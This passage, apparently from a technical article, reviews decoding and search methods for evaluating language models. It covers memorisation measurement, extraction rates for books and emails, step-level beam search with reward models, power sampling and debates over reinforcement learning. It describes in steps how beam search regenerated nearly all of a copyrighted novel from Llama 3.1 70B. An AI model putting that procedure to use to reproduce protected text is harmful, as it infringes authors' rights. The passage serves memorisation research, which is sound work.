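This requires no additional runs of the model and often saves some. If no viable partial output remains after three steps, the search stops after processing at most 110 tokens, which takes about as much compute as greedy decoding. Testing text that the model hasn't memorised therefore often takes little compute.

Freeing places in the beam usually, but not always, raises the lower bound. Cooper and colleagues construct a counterexample with a beam of width 2, where one place holds a viable partial output with a probability of 0.10 and the other holds a hopeless one with 0.50. The best extension of the viable output has a probability of 0.06, and the two extensions of the hopeless one have 0.45 and 0.05, so the viable text narrowly stays in the beam.

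Edit-distance pruning replaces the partial output that can no longer become a near copy with another that still can, which has a probability of 0.30. Its extensions, with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.12, fill both places in the beam and displace the extension with a probability of 0.06. If the two new extensions later differ too much from the target, the pruned search finds no near copy, whereas the basic search might have found one. In the experiments, however, the pruned search consistently gave a bound at least as high as the basic search did.

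The evaluator has to choose the distance measure and the limit before running a pruned search. Cooper and colleagues recommend a limit of five Levenshtein edits, since the evaluator can later filter the results for stricter limits with little loss. The basic search is more flexible because the evaluator can compare its 800 outputs with the target using any measure, including those that only make sense for finished texts.

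The evaluator can legitimately use the target text to guide the search, because the aim is to estimate how often ordinary sampling would produce a near copy, and that frequency doesn't depend on how the near copies were found. However, someone who lacks the text couldn't run the same search to obtain it.

### The Gatsby passage

The first section listed three continuations of a *Great Gatsby* passage under the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 1. Each measurement gives a different picture of how well the model knows this passage:

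| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, exact match | No |
| Greedy decoding, near-verbatim match | Yes |
| Probability of the exact text | 0.1431 |
| Total for the three listed continuations | 0.3579 |
| Total for all near copies that the search found | 0.716 |

The three listed continuations account for half of the 0.716 total. The rest comes from other near copies among the search's 800 outputs, and each of these copies is less likely to attract attention on its own.

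The exact text makes up 20% of the near-verbatim probability. It would take 20 draws to have a 95% chance of obtaining the exact text, but only three to have that chance of obtaining a near copy. If the evaluator wants to know whether users will see a recognisable copy, the exact-match figure understates the risk about fivefold.

### Extraction rates by model and text

Cooper and colleagues ran the basic search on the opening 100 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia articles from the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they counted these shares of the passages as extractable:

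| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Teacher-forced scoring | 1.61% | Not feasible |
| Beam search, B = 20 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing near copies raises the greedy rate to about 1.6%, and so does replacing greedy decoding with exact probabilities. Doing both raises it to 2.57%, more than four times the rate from the usual test. The search and scoring results use the threshold of 0.001. Comparable articles written after the model's training produced almost no hits.

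The rates are much higher for some books. For these, the researchers used the search with edit-distance pruning and took a new 100-token passage every 20 characters. They also ran the basic search on Enron emails, using Pythia models. The near-verbatim rates for *The Great Gatsby* below follow from the published counts of 240, 535 and 4,324 extractable passages out of 13,390:

| Model and text | Greedy, exact | Teacher-forced, exact | Search, exact | Search, near-verbatim |
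|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47% | 1.21% | 1.22% | 1.79% |
| Llama 2 13B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.79% | 2.46% | 2.44% | 4.00% |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.91% | 20.30% | 32.29% |
| Llama 2 70B, *Winnie the Pooh* | 3.75% | 10.86% | 10.70% | 15.64% |
| Llama 2 70B, *Orlando* | 0.11% | 0.31% | 0.29% | just over 0.4% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.52% | 6.10% | 7.80% |

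The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but 18 times as many extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby*. The rate also depends on the book, since the same 70-billion-parameter model has memorised very little of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. The passages from each book overlap heavily, so one well-memorised page contributes many hits, and the 4,324 passages aren't independent pieces of evidence.

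For the 70-billion-parameter model, most passages that qualify only because of near copies are well above the threshold. Their near-verbatim probability averages 0.086, which is 86 times the threshold. Across all passages in the book, extractable or not, allowing near copies raises the probability by at least 0.1 for 12.7% of them.

The greedy test understates some rates more than others, so it can also distort comparisons. The Enron rate for Pythia 12B is 6.3 times the Wikipedia rate for OLMo 2 32B under greedy exact matching, but only three times under near-verbatim search. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the training data, since the Enron collection contains many duplicate emails.

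How much near copies contribute also changes with model size, and not always in the same direction. Cooper and colleagues calculate what share of each extractable passage's near-verbatim probability belongs to the exact text. Larger Pythia models have memorised the exact wording of the Enron emails better, with the median share rising from 4.7% at 1 billion parameters to 61.9% at 12 billion.

For *The Great Gatsby*, the median share falls as Llama 2 gets larger, from 27.5% for the smallest model to 12.9% among the passages that first become extractable at 70 billion parameters. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on several editions with different spelling and punctuation, or may have learned to vary such details. Counting only exact matches would therefore miss a growing part of the memorisation in one family of models and a shrinking part in another.

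### What the search misses

Comparing beam search with teacher-forced scoring shows how many exact matches the search missed. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the exact-match rate was 20.91% by scoring and 20.30% by search, and the search missed 86 passages out of about 2,800.

Beam search missed more of the exact matches in the experiments without edit-distance pruning. For OLMo 2, it found 80% as many exact matches as teacher-forced scoring with the 7-billion-parameter model and 88% as many with the 32-billion-parameter model. For Pythia on the Enron emails, it found 80% as many with the smallest model and 94% as many with the two largest. The missed passages had low probabilities. Larger models tend to assign higher probabilities to memorised passages, which would explain why the search misses fewer of them.

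Pruning by edit distance is probably part of the reason for the better result on *The Great Gatsby*, where the search found 97% as many. The texts and models also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to pruning.

An evaluator can recover the lost exact matches with little extra compute by also running teacher-forced scoring on every passage. The evaluator can then add the exact text's probability to the total if the text isn't already on the search's list, since otherwise it would be counted twice. The total is still a lower bound, apart from rounding, because the exact text is one more distinct output.

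Near copies have no comparable check, since there are too many to score. The search may miss a larger share of their probability than it does for exact text, because that probability can be spread over many variants, each too improbable to stay in the beam. The near-verbatim rates in the tables should therefore be read as minimums.

### Regenerating a whole book

In all of these measurements, beam search helps to calculate how often sampling would produce a text. It can also generate the text itself. Sampling may take a thousand draws to produce a passage with a probability of 0.001. Beam search gives the same output every time, so it returns the passage on the first attempt or never. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* notes that beam search can sometimes extract such passages in a single attempt.

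The same paper reports using beam search to regenerate almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a 304-page book, from Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt contained only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, followed by the first six tokens of the book's first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D".

The program was about 100 lines of ordinary generation code, and it worked in rounds:

1. Run a beam search of width 8 to generate the next 50 tokens.
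2. Add the best output to the text so far and use the result as the next prompt.
3. Once the prompt reaches 3,000 tokens, remove the oldest 50 tokens whenever 50 new ones are added.

After the opening words drop out of the prompt, the model continues only from text it has generated. A book of about 100,000 tokens takes about 2,000 rounds.

The model tended to predict an end-of-text token at the end of a chapter. The researchers replaced this token with the next chapter heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE", and the model carried on. This gave the model a little outside help, since the program kept count of the chapters, but the model still had to produce everything after each heading.

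To compare the result with the original, the researchers removed the underscores that mark italics, made the ellipses consistent, and split both texts into words. They then measured how much of the text matched in long shared stretches. The similarity score was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in spacing, capitalisation and other formatting, although the model occasionally skipped a single-line paragraph.

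Each round kept only the best 50-token partial output and discarded the other seven, so the program could not revise earlier choices to find the most probable book overall. The method still worked because the model was almost certain of the next words nearly everywhere.

The long prompt probably contributed a lot to that certainty. Carlini and colleagues had already found that models reproduce more memorised text when given more context. In a test set that deliberately included many duplicated passages, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of targets after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. For *Harry Potter*, longer prompts raised the extraction probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B to 100% or close to it. Because the regenerated text was nearly perfect, it could serve as almost 3,000 tokens of genuine context, and the model kept reproducing the book despite small errors.

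The researchers call the result an existence proof. They chose these settings after trying a few search configurations and short prompts, and they chose this book because earlier measurements had shown that the model had memorised nearly all of it. Those measurements used teacher-forced scoring on 200 books and 14 models to calculate coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one 50-token target whose extraction probability reaches a given threshold.

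For Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*, coverage was about 96% at a threshold of 0.001 and still 43% at 0.5. Few books came close, and coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 were extractable from the same model. At a threshold of 0.01, coverage was 0.38% for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* and 91% for *Harry Potter*.

The paper describes *Harry Potter* as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the other books tested. With a less thoroughly memorised book, the same procedure would probably diverge from the original text at the first passage the model hadn't memorised. From then on, each prompt would contain more invented text and less of the original.

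For books between these extremes, the result depends heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But those prompts came from the book itself, and a program that had to generate its own context might never reach the passages the model has memorised.

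## Searching for correct answers instead of likely ones

An evaluator measuring memorisation has the exact text and can expect it to be probable if the model has memorised it. In tests of mathematics, programming or science, the evaluator may know the final answer, such as 408, but not how the model will word its solution, and the model's most probable output may be wrong, as in the multiplication example from the first section.

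The lower bound from the previous section is also of little use here. It would be the total probability of the solutions ending in 408 that a search finds. A model that solves a problem half the time may do so through a vast number of different solutions, each with a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁰, so the total for 800 of them would be close to zero. Drawing 100 samples and counting the right answers gives a far better estimate.

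A search for correct answers therefore needs a scorer that ranks partial solutions by how promising they are. The scorer can be the model's own probability or a second model trained to recognise good reasoning, and the results depend heavily on which one the evaluator uses.

### Searching over reasoning steps

Step-level beam search extends each partial solution by a whole reasoning step, such as a paragraph of working, instead of a single token. In the version that Dalal and colleagues study, each round works like this:

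1. The model samples B possible next steps for each of the B partial solutions in the beam, which gives B² candidates.
2. The scorer rates every candidate.
3. The program keeps the B candidates with the highest ratings and discards the rest.

The rounds continue until the solutions are complete or reach a maximum number of steps. At B = 1, each round has only one candidate, so the scorer has no effect and the search is ordinary sampling.

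Unlike a token-level search, a step-level search considers only the continuations it samples, so its result can vary between runs, and it misses any good step it doesn't sample. Its ratings also don't measure how often the model would write the same solution without help.

Some searches, such as Tree of Thoughts, ask the model to rate its own steps. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes Tree of Thoughts as a tree search that can look ahead and return to earlier steps. Beam search can't return to a step it has pruned. Other searches use a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. Training one with human labels for every step is expensive. Math-Shepherd, the process reward model in the experiment below, avoids this expense by estimating the quality of a step from sampled continuations.

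### The best of many noisy scores

A scorer's mistakes matter more when it has more candidates to choose from. Suppose its ratings are right on average but include random noise. If it rates one wrong step, the noise is as likely to lower the rating as to raise it. If it rates 15 wrong steps, the highest rating will nearly always be too high, exceeding the steps' true quality by an average of 1.74 times the standard deviation of the noise.

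Dalal and colleagues use this effect to ask how large a pool of candidates a scorer can handle. They model each rating as the candidate's true quality plus noise, and they make these assumptions:

- The noise follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ, for every candidate, and is independent from one candidate to the next.
- Exactly one of the n candidates is correct. The other n − 1 are wrong and equally bad.
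- The correct candidate's true quality is higher by a fixed gap, Δ.

The correct candidate gets one rating, which on average equals its true quality. The best of the wrong ratings exceeds the wrong candidates' true quality by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Search is safe as long as this inflation is smaller than the gap. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

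With B² candidates per round, the largest useful beam width is the square root of n, rounded down:

| Gap divided by noise (Δ/σ) | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Because the ratio is squared inside an exponential, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues conclude that improving the scorer helps more than widening the beam.

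The formula gives a cautious minimum. Dalal and colleagues point out that a search keeps B candidates, so the correct one can survive without ranking first. Their approximation also overstates the inflation in small pools. For seven wrong candidates, it gives 1.97σ instead of the exact 1.35σ. With exact values, a ratio of 2 would allow about 28 candidates and a width of 5.

The assumption that only one candidate is correct matters most. In practice, a larger pool usually contains more correct steps as well as more wrong ones. Suppose 30% of the steps a model samples are correct and the gap equals the noise, a case where the formula allows no search at all. The better-rated of two samples is then correct 41% of the time, and the best-rated of four 52%. Under these conditions, a larger pool always helps, however noisy the scorer is. So if accuracy falls as the beam widens, noise alone is probably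 not the cause. The scorer may prefer wrong steps, or its errors may be related.

The scorer's errors seem likely to be correlated across candidates, because a scorer that overrates a common mistake will overrate it in every candidate that contains it. Dalal and colleagues treat the noise as independent because the model samples each candidate separately and the scorer rates it in a separate pass.

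### The MR-BEN experiment

Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects from mathematics to medicine. The models that wrote the solutions had seven to eight billion parameters. One scorer was the writing model's own perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable on average. The other was Math-Shepherd, itself a seven-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of questions solved, averaged over subjects and three runs:

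| Scorer and model | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity, Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Math-Shepherd, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

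With perplexity as the scorer, search did not improve Qwen's score and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With Math-Shepherd as the scorer, the same search raised scores by 3.4 to 8.9 points, and the weakest model improved the most.

Perplexity sometimes ranked wrong solutions above right ones. In one biology question, the search dropped the path to the right answer because a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. The top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of the 2,770 selections in that subject. Dalal and colleagues also looked at 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly with one sample but incorrectly at width 4, and found that the wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores.

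That pattern suggests that the scorer systematically favours the wrong text, beyond any random error. One possible reason is that Dalal and colleagues computed perplexity over the prompt and all the steps so far. A step that only adds predictable sentences improves this average without bringing the solution any closer.

The experiment supports the claim that the scorer matters more than the width, but it is a weak test of the formula. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure the gap or the noise directly, so they couldn't predict a width and check it. They stopped at width 4 because a run on one subject took about a week on one graphics processor. The Math-Shepherd results were still highest at that width, so we don't know the width at which a good scorer stops helping. Some differences are also uncertain. The standard error for Llama at width 4 with perplexity is 3.4 points, though part of that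 reflects differences between subjects.

The check that takes an evaluator the least effort is to compare beam widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions with known answers. If width 2 doesn't help, a wider beam with the same scorer probably won't either. Very small differences between the top scores also suggest that a wider beam may not help, and the evaluator can see these without knowing the answers.

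### Beam search as a source of candidates

An evaluator can also use token-level beam search only to produce candidates, then choose among them with another method. He, Wang and colleagues tried this with programming problems in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026). They obtained 18 programs per problem, ran them all on the same automatically generated inputs and grouped the programs that behaved alike. Their method then returned the most typical program from the larger of two groups. It needs no known outputs because it relies on correct programs agreeing with each other.

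They compared beam search with repeated sampling and with 18 rewordings of the prompt. The figures are the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen2.5-Coder models solved:

| Source of the 18 programs | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 29.4 | 44.8 |
| Beam search | 36.6 | 46.6 |
| Repeated sampling | 38.9 | 47.9 |
| Reworded prompts | 36.8 | 49.1 |

Beam search gained less than repeated sampling for both models, probably because its outputs tend to be similar, which also makes it good at finding near copies of a memorised passage. Its 18 programs may be slight variations on one idea, and if that idea is wrong, they will all have the same wrong behaviour. However, the differences are only one or two points, and He and colleagues ran this comparison once.

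### Branching on the first token

Other changes to decoding have uncovered abilities that greedy decoding misses. In an early example, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) took the ten most probable first tokens of an answer and continued each one greedily. They gave base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, a bare question-and-answer prompt.

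One problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that price. Greedy decoding immediately gave the wrong answer, $60. The branch from the last of the ten candidate first tokens began with "We can calculate", continued with step-by-step working and ended with the correct answer, $64.

Finding such a branch is only half the task, since the program still has to choose it. Wang and Zhou looked at the tokens of the final answer and averaged the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. This difference was 0.994 for the worked solution and 0.029 for the greedy answer. They compared it with other ways to rank the ten branches, using the PaLM-2 Large model:

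| Choice among ten branches | First 100 GSM8K problems | Was this celebrity born in an even or odd year? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (no branching) | 44% | 57% |
| Highest total probability | 37% | 55% |
| Highest average log probability | 51% | 57% |
| Greatest confidence in the final answer | 72% | 95% |

GSM8K is a set of school math problems. Every row except the first used the same branches, so the gain came from looking at the answer's tokens instead of the whole text. An evaluator who ranked the branches by total probability would have concluded that branching makes the model worse.

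Ordinary beam search did worse than greedy decoding on the full GSM8K test with the base model Mistral-7B. Greedy decoding solved 9.9% of problems, a beam of width 10 solved 6.7%, and branching solved 25.1%. Beam search and branching both follow ten partial outputs, but beam search can fill its beam with short, direct answers, while branching keeps ten different beginnings to the end.

The ability was fairly easy to elicit. Just telling PaLM-2 Large to reason step by step raised its GSM8K score to 75.1%, compared with 63.2% from branching without that instruction. Branching also helped less as tasks got harder. On a puzzle about tracking a coin, it raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Today's reasoning models write out their working by default, so branching should improve their scores much less.

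The first token of an answer still matters for factual questions. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

Sok and colleagues acknowledge that a correct first token is also a hint. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To separate knowledge from guessing, the researchers compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and were about equally probable. The four models they tested continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

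But the models could rarely find the right beginning by themselves. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B generate an answer from each of 36 possible first characters, then selected the answer that the model scored highest. At least one candidate was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the gain was only about the same as with beam search because the highest-scoring answer was usually the one the model would have given anyway.

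### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A less extreme alternative to searching for the mode is to sample at random but favour probable outputs. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete output to a power, α, and rescale the results to sum to one. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as α grows it approaches a search for the mode.

Low temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, which can give different results from sharpening it over whole sequences. Suppose the first token is either a, with probability 0.44 and only one possible continuation, or b, with probability 0.56 and two equally likely continuations. The complete outputs have probabilities of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. Whole-sequence sharpening with α = 2 squares these to 0.194, 0.078 and 0.078, so the output beginning with a comes up 55% of the time. A temperature of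 0.5 instead squares the first-token probabilities, 0.44 and 0.56, so a comes up only 38% of the time. The results differ because whole-sequence sharpening squares b's probability after it has been split between two continuations, while low temperature squares it before the split.

Sampling from this distribution exactly would require the probabilities of all possible outputs. Karan and Du approximate it by revising a draft. Their program generates 192 tokens, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version, mainly by comparing the two versions' probabilities. It does this ten times before adding the next 192 tokens. For solutions of average length, this generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

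They used α = 4 and compared the results with models that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. MATH500 is a set of competition problems and HumanEval a set of short programming tasks:

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
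| Base model, sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 74.0% | 56.1% |

Without further training or an outside scorer, the base models came within four points of the trained ones on mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B did better on programming. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement and requires no extra computation.

Sharpening can also lower accuracy. In the multiplication example from the first section, ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time. With α = 2 that falls to 47%, and with α = 4 to 1.4%, because the wrong output "398" is more probable than any single correct one. Sharpening helps only when correct solutions tend to be individually more probable than wrong ones.

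Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these methods don't sample from the sharpened distribution. They examined several, including one that follows 64 partial outputs at once. By the end of a solution, the 64 outputs had six different beginnings among them. In effect, the method kept the most probable text and discarded the rest.

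To test this, they built a simpler method that does so openly. It writes 16 partial outputs, keeps the four most probable after every 64 tokens and copies them to restore the 16. This is close to a step-level beam search of width 4 with the model's own probability as the scorer. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where GPQA is a set of difficult science questions:

| Procedure | Base model, MATH500 | Base model, GPQA | Instruct model, MATH500 | Instruct model, GPQA |
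|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 28.6% | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% | 75.4% | 35.1% |
| Sharpened sampling (64 outputs) | 70.6% | 31.9% | 76.9% | 35.8% |
| Keep the best 4 of 16 | 70.0% | 29.7% | 76.9% | 32.6% |

The simple method matches sharpened sampling on mathematics, which supports Talwar and colleagues' argument and helps reconcile their results with the MR-BEN experiment. Searching for probable text raised the base model's mathematics score by seven points over low-temperature sampling, but raised the instruction-trained version's score by only 1.5, and it lowered both models' scores on GPQA. Dalal and colleagues tested only instruction-trained models, mostly on subjects other than mathematics, so their finding that perplexity doesn't help may not extend to base models on mathematics.

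Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. The instruction-trained Qwen model reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results in their comparison. The base model gave answers that were far too short, much like the translation systems whose most likely output was empty. The cruder methods had avoided this problem only because they never came close to matching the sharpened distribution.

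### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

These results are relevant to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train reasoning models. The training program samples several solutions to a problem, checks the answers automatically and makes the correct solutions more probable. If the base model could already produce those solutions, training may only have made them easier to obtain.

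Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k (success within k samples, described in the first section). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts.

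More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

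The sampling settings could have favoured the base models. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p truncation at 0.95, which makes some solutions impossible to sample in any number of attempts. Training makes a model's distribution more concentrated, so the same settings may exclude more of the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues checked this by raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, which narrowed the gap between the two models but didn't close it.

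They conclude that current reinforcement learning doesn't create new reasoning abilities. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a lower total doesn't show that nothing new was learned, because a model can become able to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others. They point out that if a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't improve success within 256 attempts. That training can still make the model's solutions less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems.

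Chen and colleagues' own training runs fit this account. On two difficult benchmarks, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised success on the first attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar trade-off under standard training, after which the model newly solved 5.4% of problems but could no longer solve 6.3% of those the base model could.

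Some of these gains and losses may be due to chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, at least one of 256 attempts will succeed about 72% of the time. Two such tests of the same model would give different results for that problem about 40% of the time. Testing the base model twice would show how many problems to expect to switch between solved and unsolved without any training.

A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Even with a 1.2% success rate, it would fail all 256 attempts about one time in 20. "New" ability in these studies therefore includes solutions that the base model could already produce, but only rarely.

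Later results are mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) improved success both on the first attempt and within 256 attempts by adding teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit. As with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the new ability may come from the teacher. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's output distribution without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

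Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make solutions the model could already produce more likely, but it can also enable a model to solve some new problems, especially when training concentrates on those it still fails. The base model's success rate within 256 attempts is a poor predictor of a trained model's first-attempt score. Yue and colleagues tried six training methods, and with all of them the trained model's first-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's success rate within 256 attempts.

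Training can also make search less effective. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* points out that repeated attempts and a checker help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. If training eliminates those rare solutions, the model may do better on the first attempt but worse in a search.

### Crediting the model or the scorer

With Math-Shepherd as the scorer, Mistral-7B went from 42.3% to 51.2% on MR-BEN. Mistral generated all the text in the additional correct solutions, so in one sense the ability was its own. But it relied on a second model of the same size to select which steps to keep.

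A scorer can contribute a lot of information this way. Choosing one of 16 candidates supplies up to four bits, so choices at 24 steps could supply up to 96 bits, while specifying a three-digit answer takes only about ten. In principle, a scorer with access to the answers could steer a weak model to them even if the model could not solve the problems on its own. Sok and colleagues' results show that even one well-placed token can have a large effect.

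Success within N samples has a similar weakness, because the evaluator uses the answer key to find the correct attempt. Sok and colleagues make the point that this shows an answer to be reachable, not that the model can choose it. He and colleagues add that a coding assistant normally has to return one program. What the evaluator can claim therefore depends on what made the choice:

| What chose the answer | What the evaluator can claim |
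|---|---|
| Nothing (one sample) | How often the model is right without extra help |
| The model's own probability, confidence or majority vote | What the model can do alone with more computation |
| A separately trained scorer | What the model and that scorer can do together |
| Software tests or a proof checker | What the model can do for users who have the same check |
| The answer key | How often N attempts include a right answer |

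A combined result from the model and scorer can still be the most relevant one, for example when an evaluator wants to know what a malicious user could achieve and the scorer is free to download, because that user could realistically run both together. But it would be a mistake to report the result as the model's score and compare it with another model's score from a single sample.

Three extra tests can help separate the writer's contribution from the scorer's. The evaluator can have the scorer's underlying model solve the problems itself, or pair the same scorer with a much weaker writer. If the weak writer reaches nearly the same score, the scorer probably accounts for most of the result. The evaluator can also let the scorer choose once among complete, independent solutions, which gives it far less influence over the final answer. Dalal and colleagues compared beam widths only with each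 other, so their results don't show how much of Mistral's gain would remain in such a test.

An accurate claim about that gain would name both models, such as "Mistral-7B solved 51.2% of MR-BEN questions when Math-Shepherd selected its reasoning steps at width 4, compared with 42.3% from single samples." It is also more accurate to write "at least one of 256 attempts was correct for 70.6% of problems" than "the model can solve 70.6% of problems," which suggests that the model can identify the correct attempt.

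## What a hit or a miss shows

Suppose a search returns a passage from a book with a probability of 0.02. Apart from rounding error, this proves that the model would produce the passage in about one in 50 samples, given the same prompt and decoding settings. It doesn't show how often users will see the passage, because few of them may enter that prompt and the product may use other settings. It also doesn't explain why the passage is probable. The model may have memorised it, or the wording may be so conventional that a good language model could predict it without seeing it first.

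If the search doesn't return the passage, the evaluator learns much less, because the search may have dropped it even though the model can produce it.

### Comparing with text the model has never seen

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* recommends a matched comparison to separate memorisation from predictability. The evaluator runs the same procedure on text that the model can't have memorised, usually text written after the training data ended. If the model reproduces the new text as readily as the old, reproducing the old text is no evidence of memorisation.

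An extreme example is a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 32B copied 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written later. Without the second figure, the first might look like evidence of memorisation.

The same problem can occur in a serious test. One published method searches for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. With slightly changed success criteria, Llama 2 13B passed this test for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but passing this test doesn't prove it.

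The new texts serve as matched controls, so they should resemble the candidate passages in source, format and length, and the evaluator should select both in the same way. The evaluator uses the control scores to set a threshold and claims memorisation only for candidates that score above it.

### A worked case with 99 controls

The paper makes this comparison precise with a conformal test, which uses only the ranking of the scores. With N controls, the p-value of a candidate is:

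p = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose an evaluator has 99 controls, and their five highest scores are 0.0020, 0.0005, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00002. A candidate passage scores 0.0004. Two controls score higher, so the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03.

Before looking at any scores, the evaluator chooses a false-positive rate, α, which is the acceptable chance of claiming memorisation for a passage the model has never seen. The evaluator makes the claim if the p-value is at most α. This is the same as requiring the candidate to score above the Kth-highest control, where K is α × (N + 1), rounded down:

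| False-positive rate | K | Score to beat | Claim for the 0.0004 candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.00002 | Yes |
| 1% | 1 | 0.0020 | No |
| 0.1% | 0 | None | Never possible |

If the candidate were just another unseen passage, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would rank in the top five 5% of the time, however the scores are distributed. But 99 controls can't support a false-positive rate below 1%, no matter how high the candidate scores. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

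The chosen rate of false claims is an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate lies between about 0.03% and 0.20% for 95% of possible sets. The rate applies to each passage separately, so an evaluator who tests 1,000 unseen passages at a 5% rate should expect about 50 false claims.

Poorly matched controls can undermine the test. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the evaluator will claim memorisation too often. If some controls quote older text that was in the training data, the threshold will be too high, which hides real memorisation but doesn't produce false claims.

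### False positives by length

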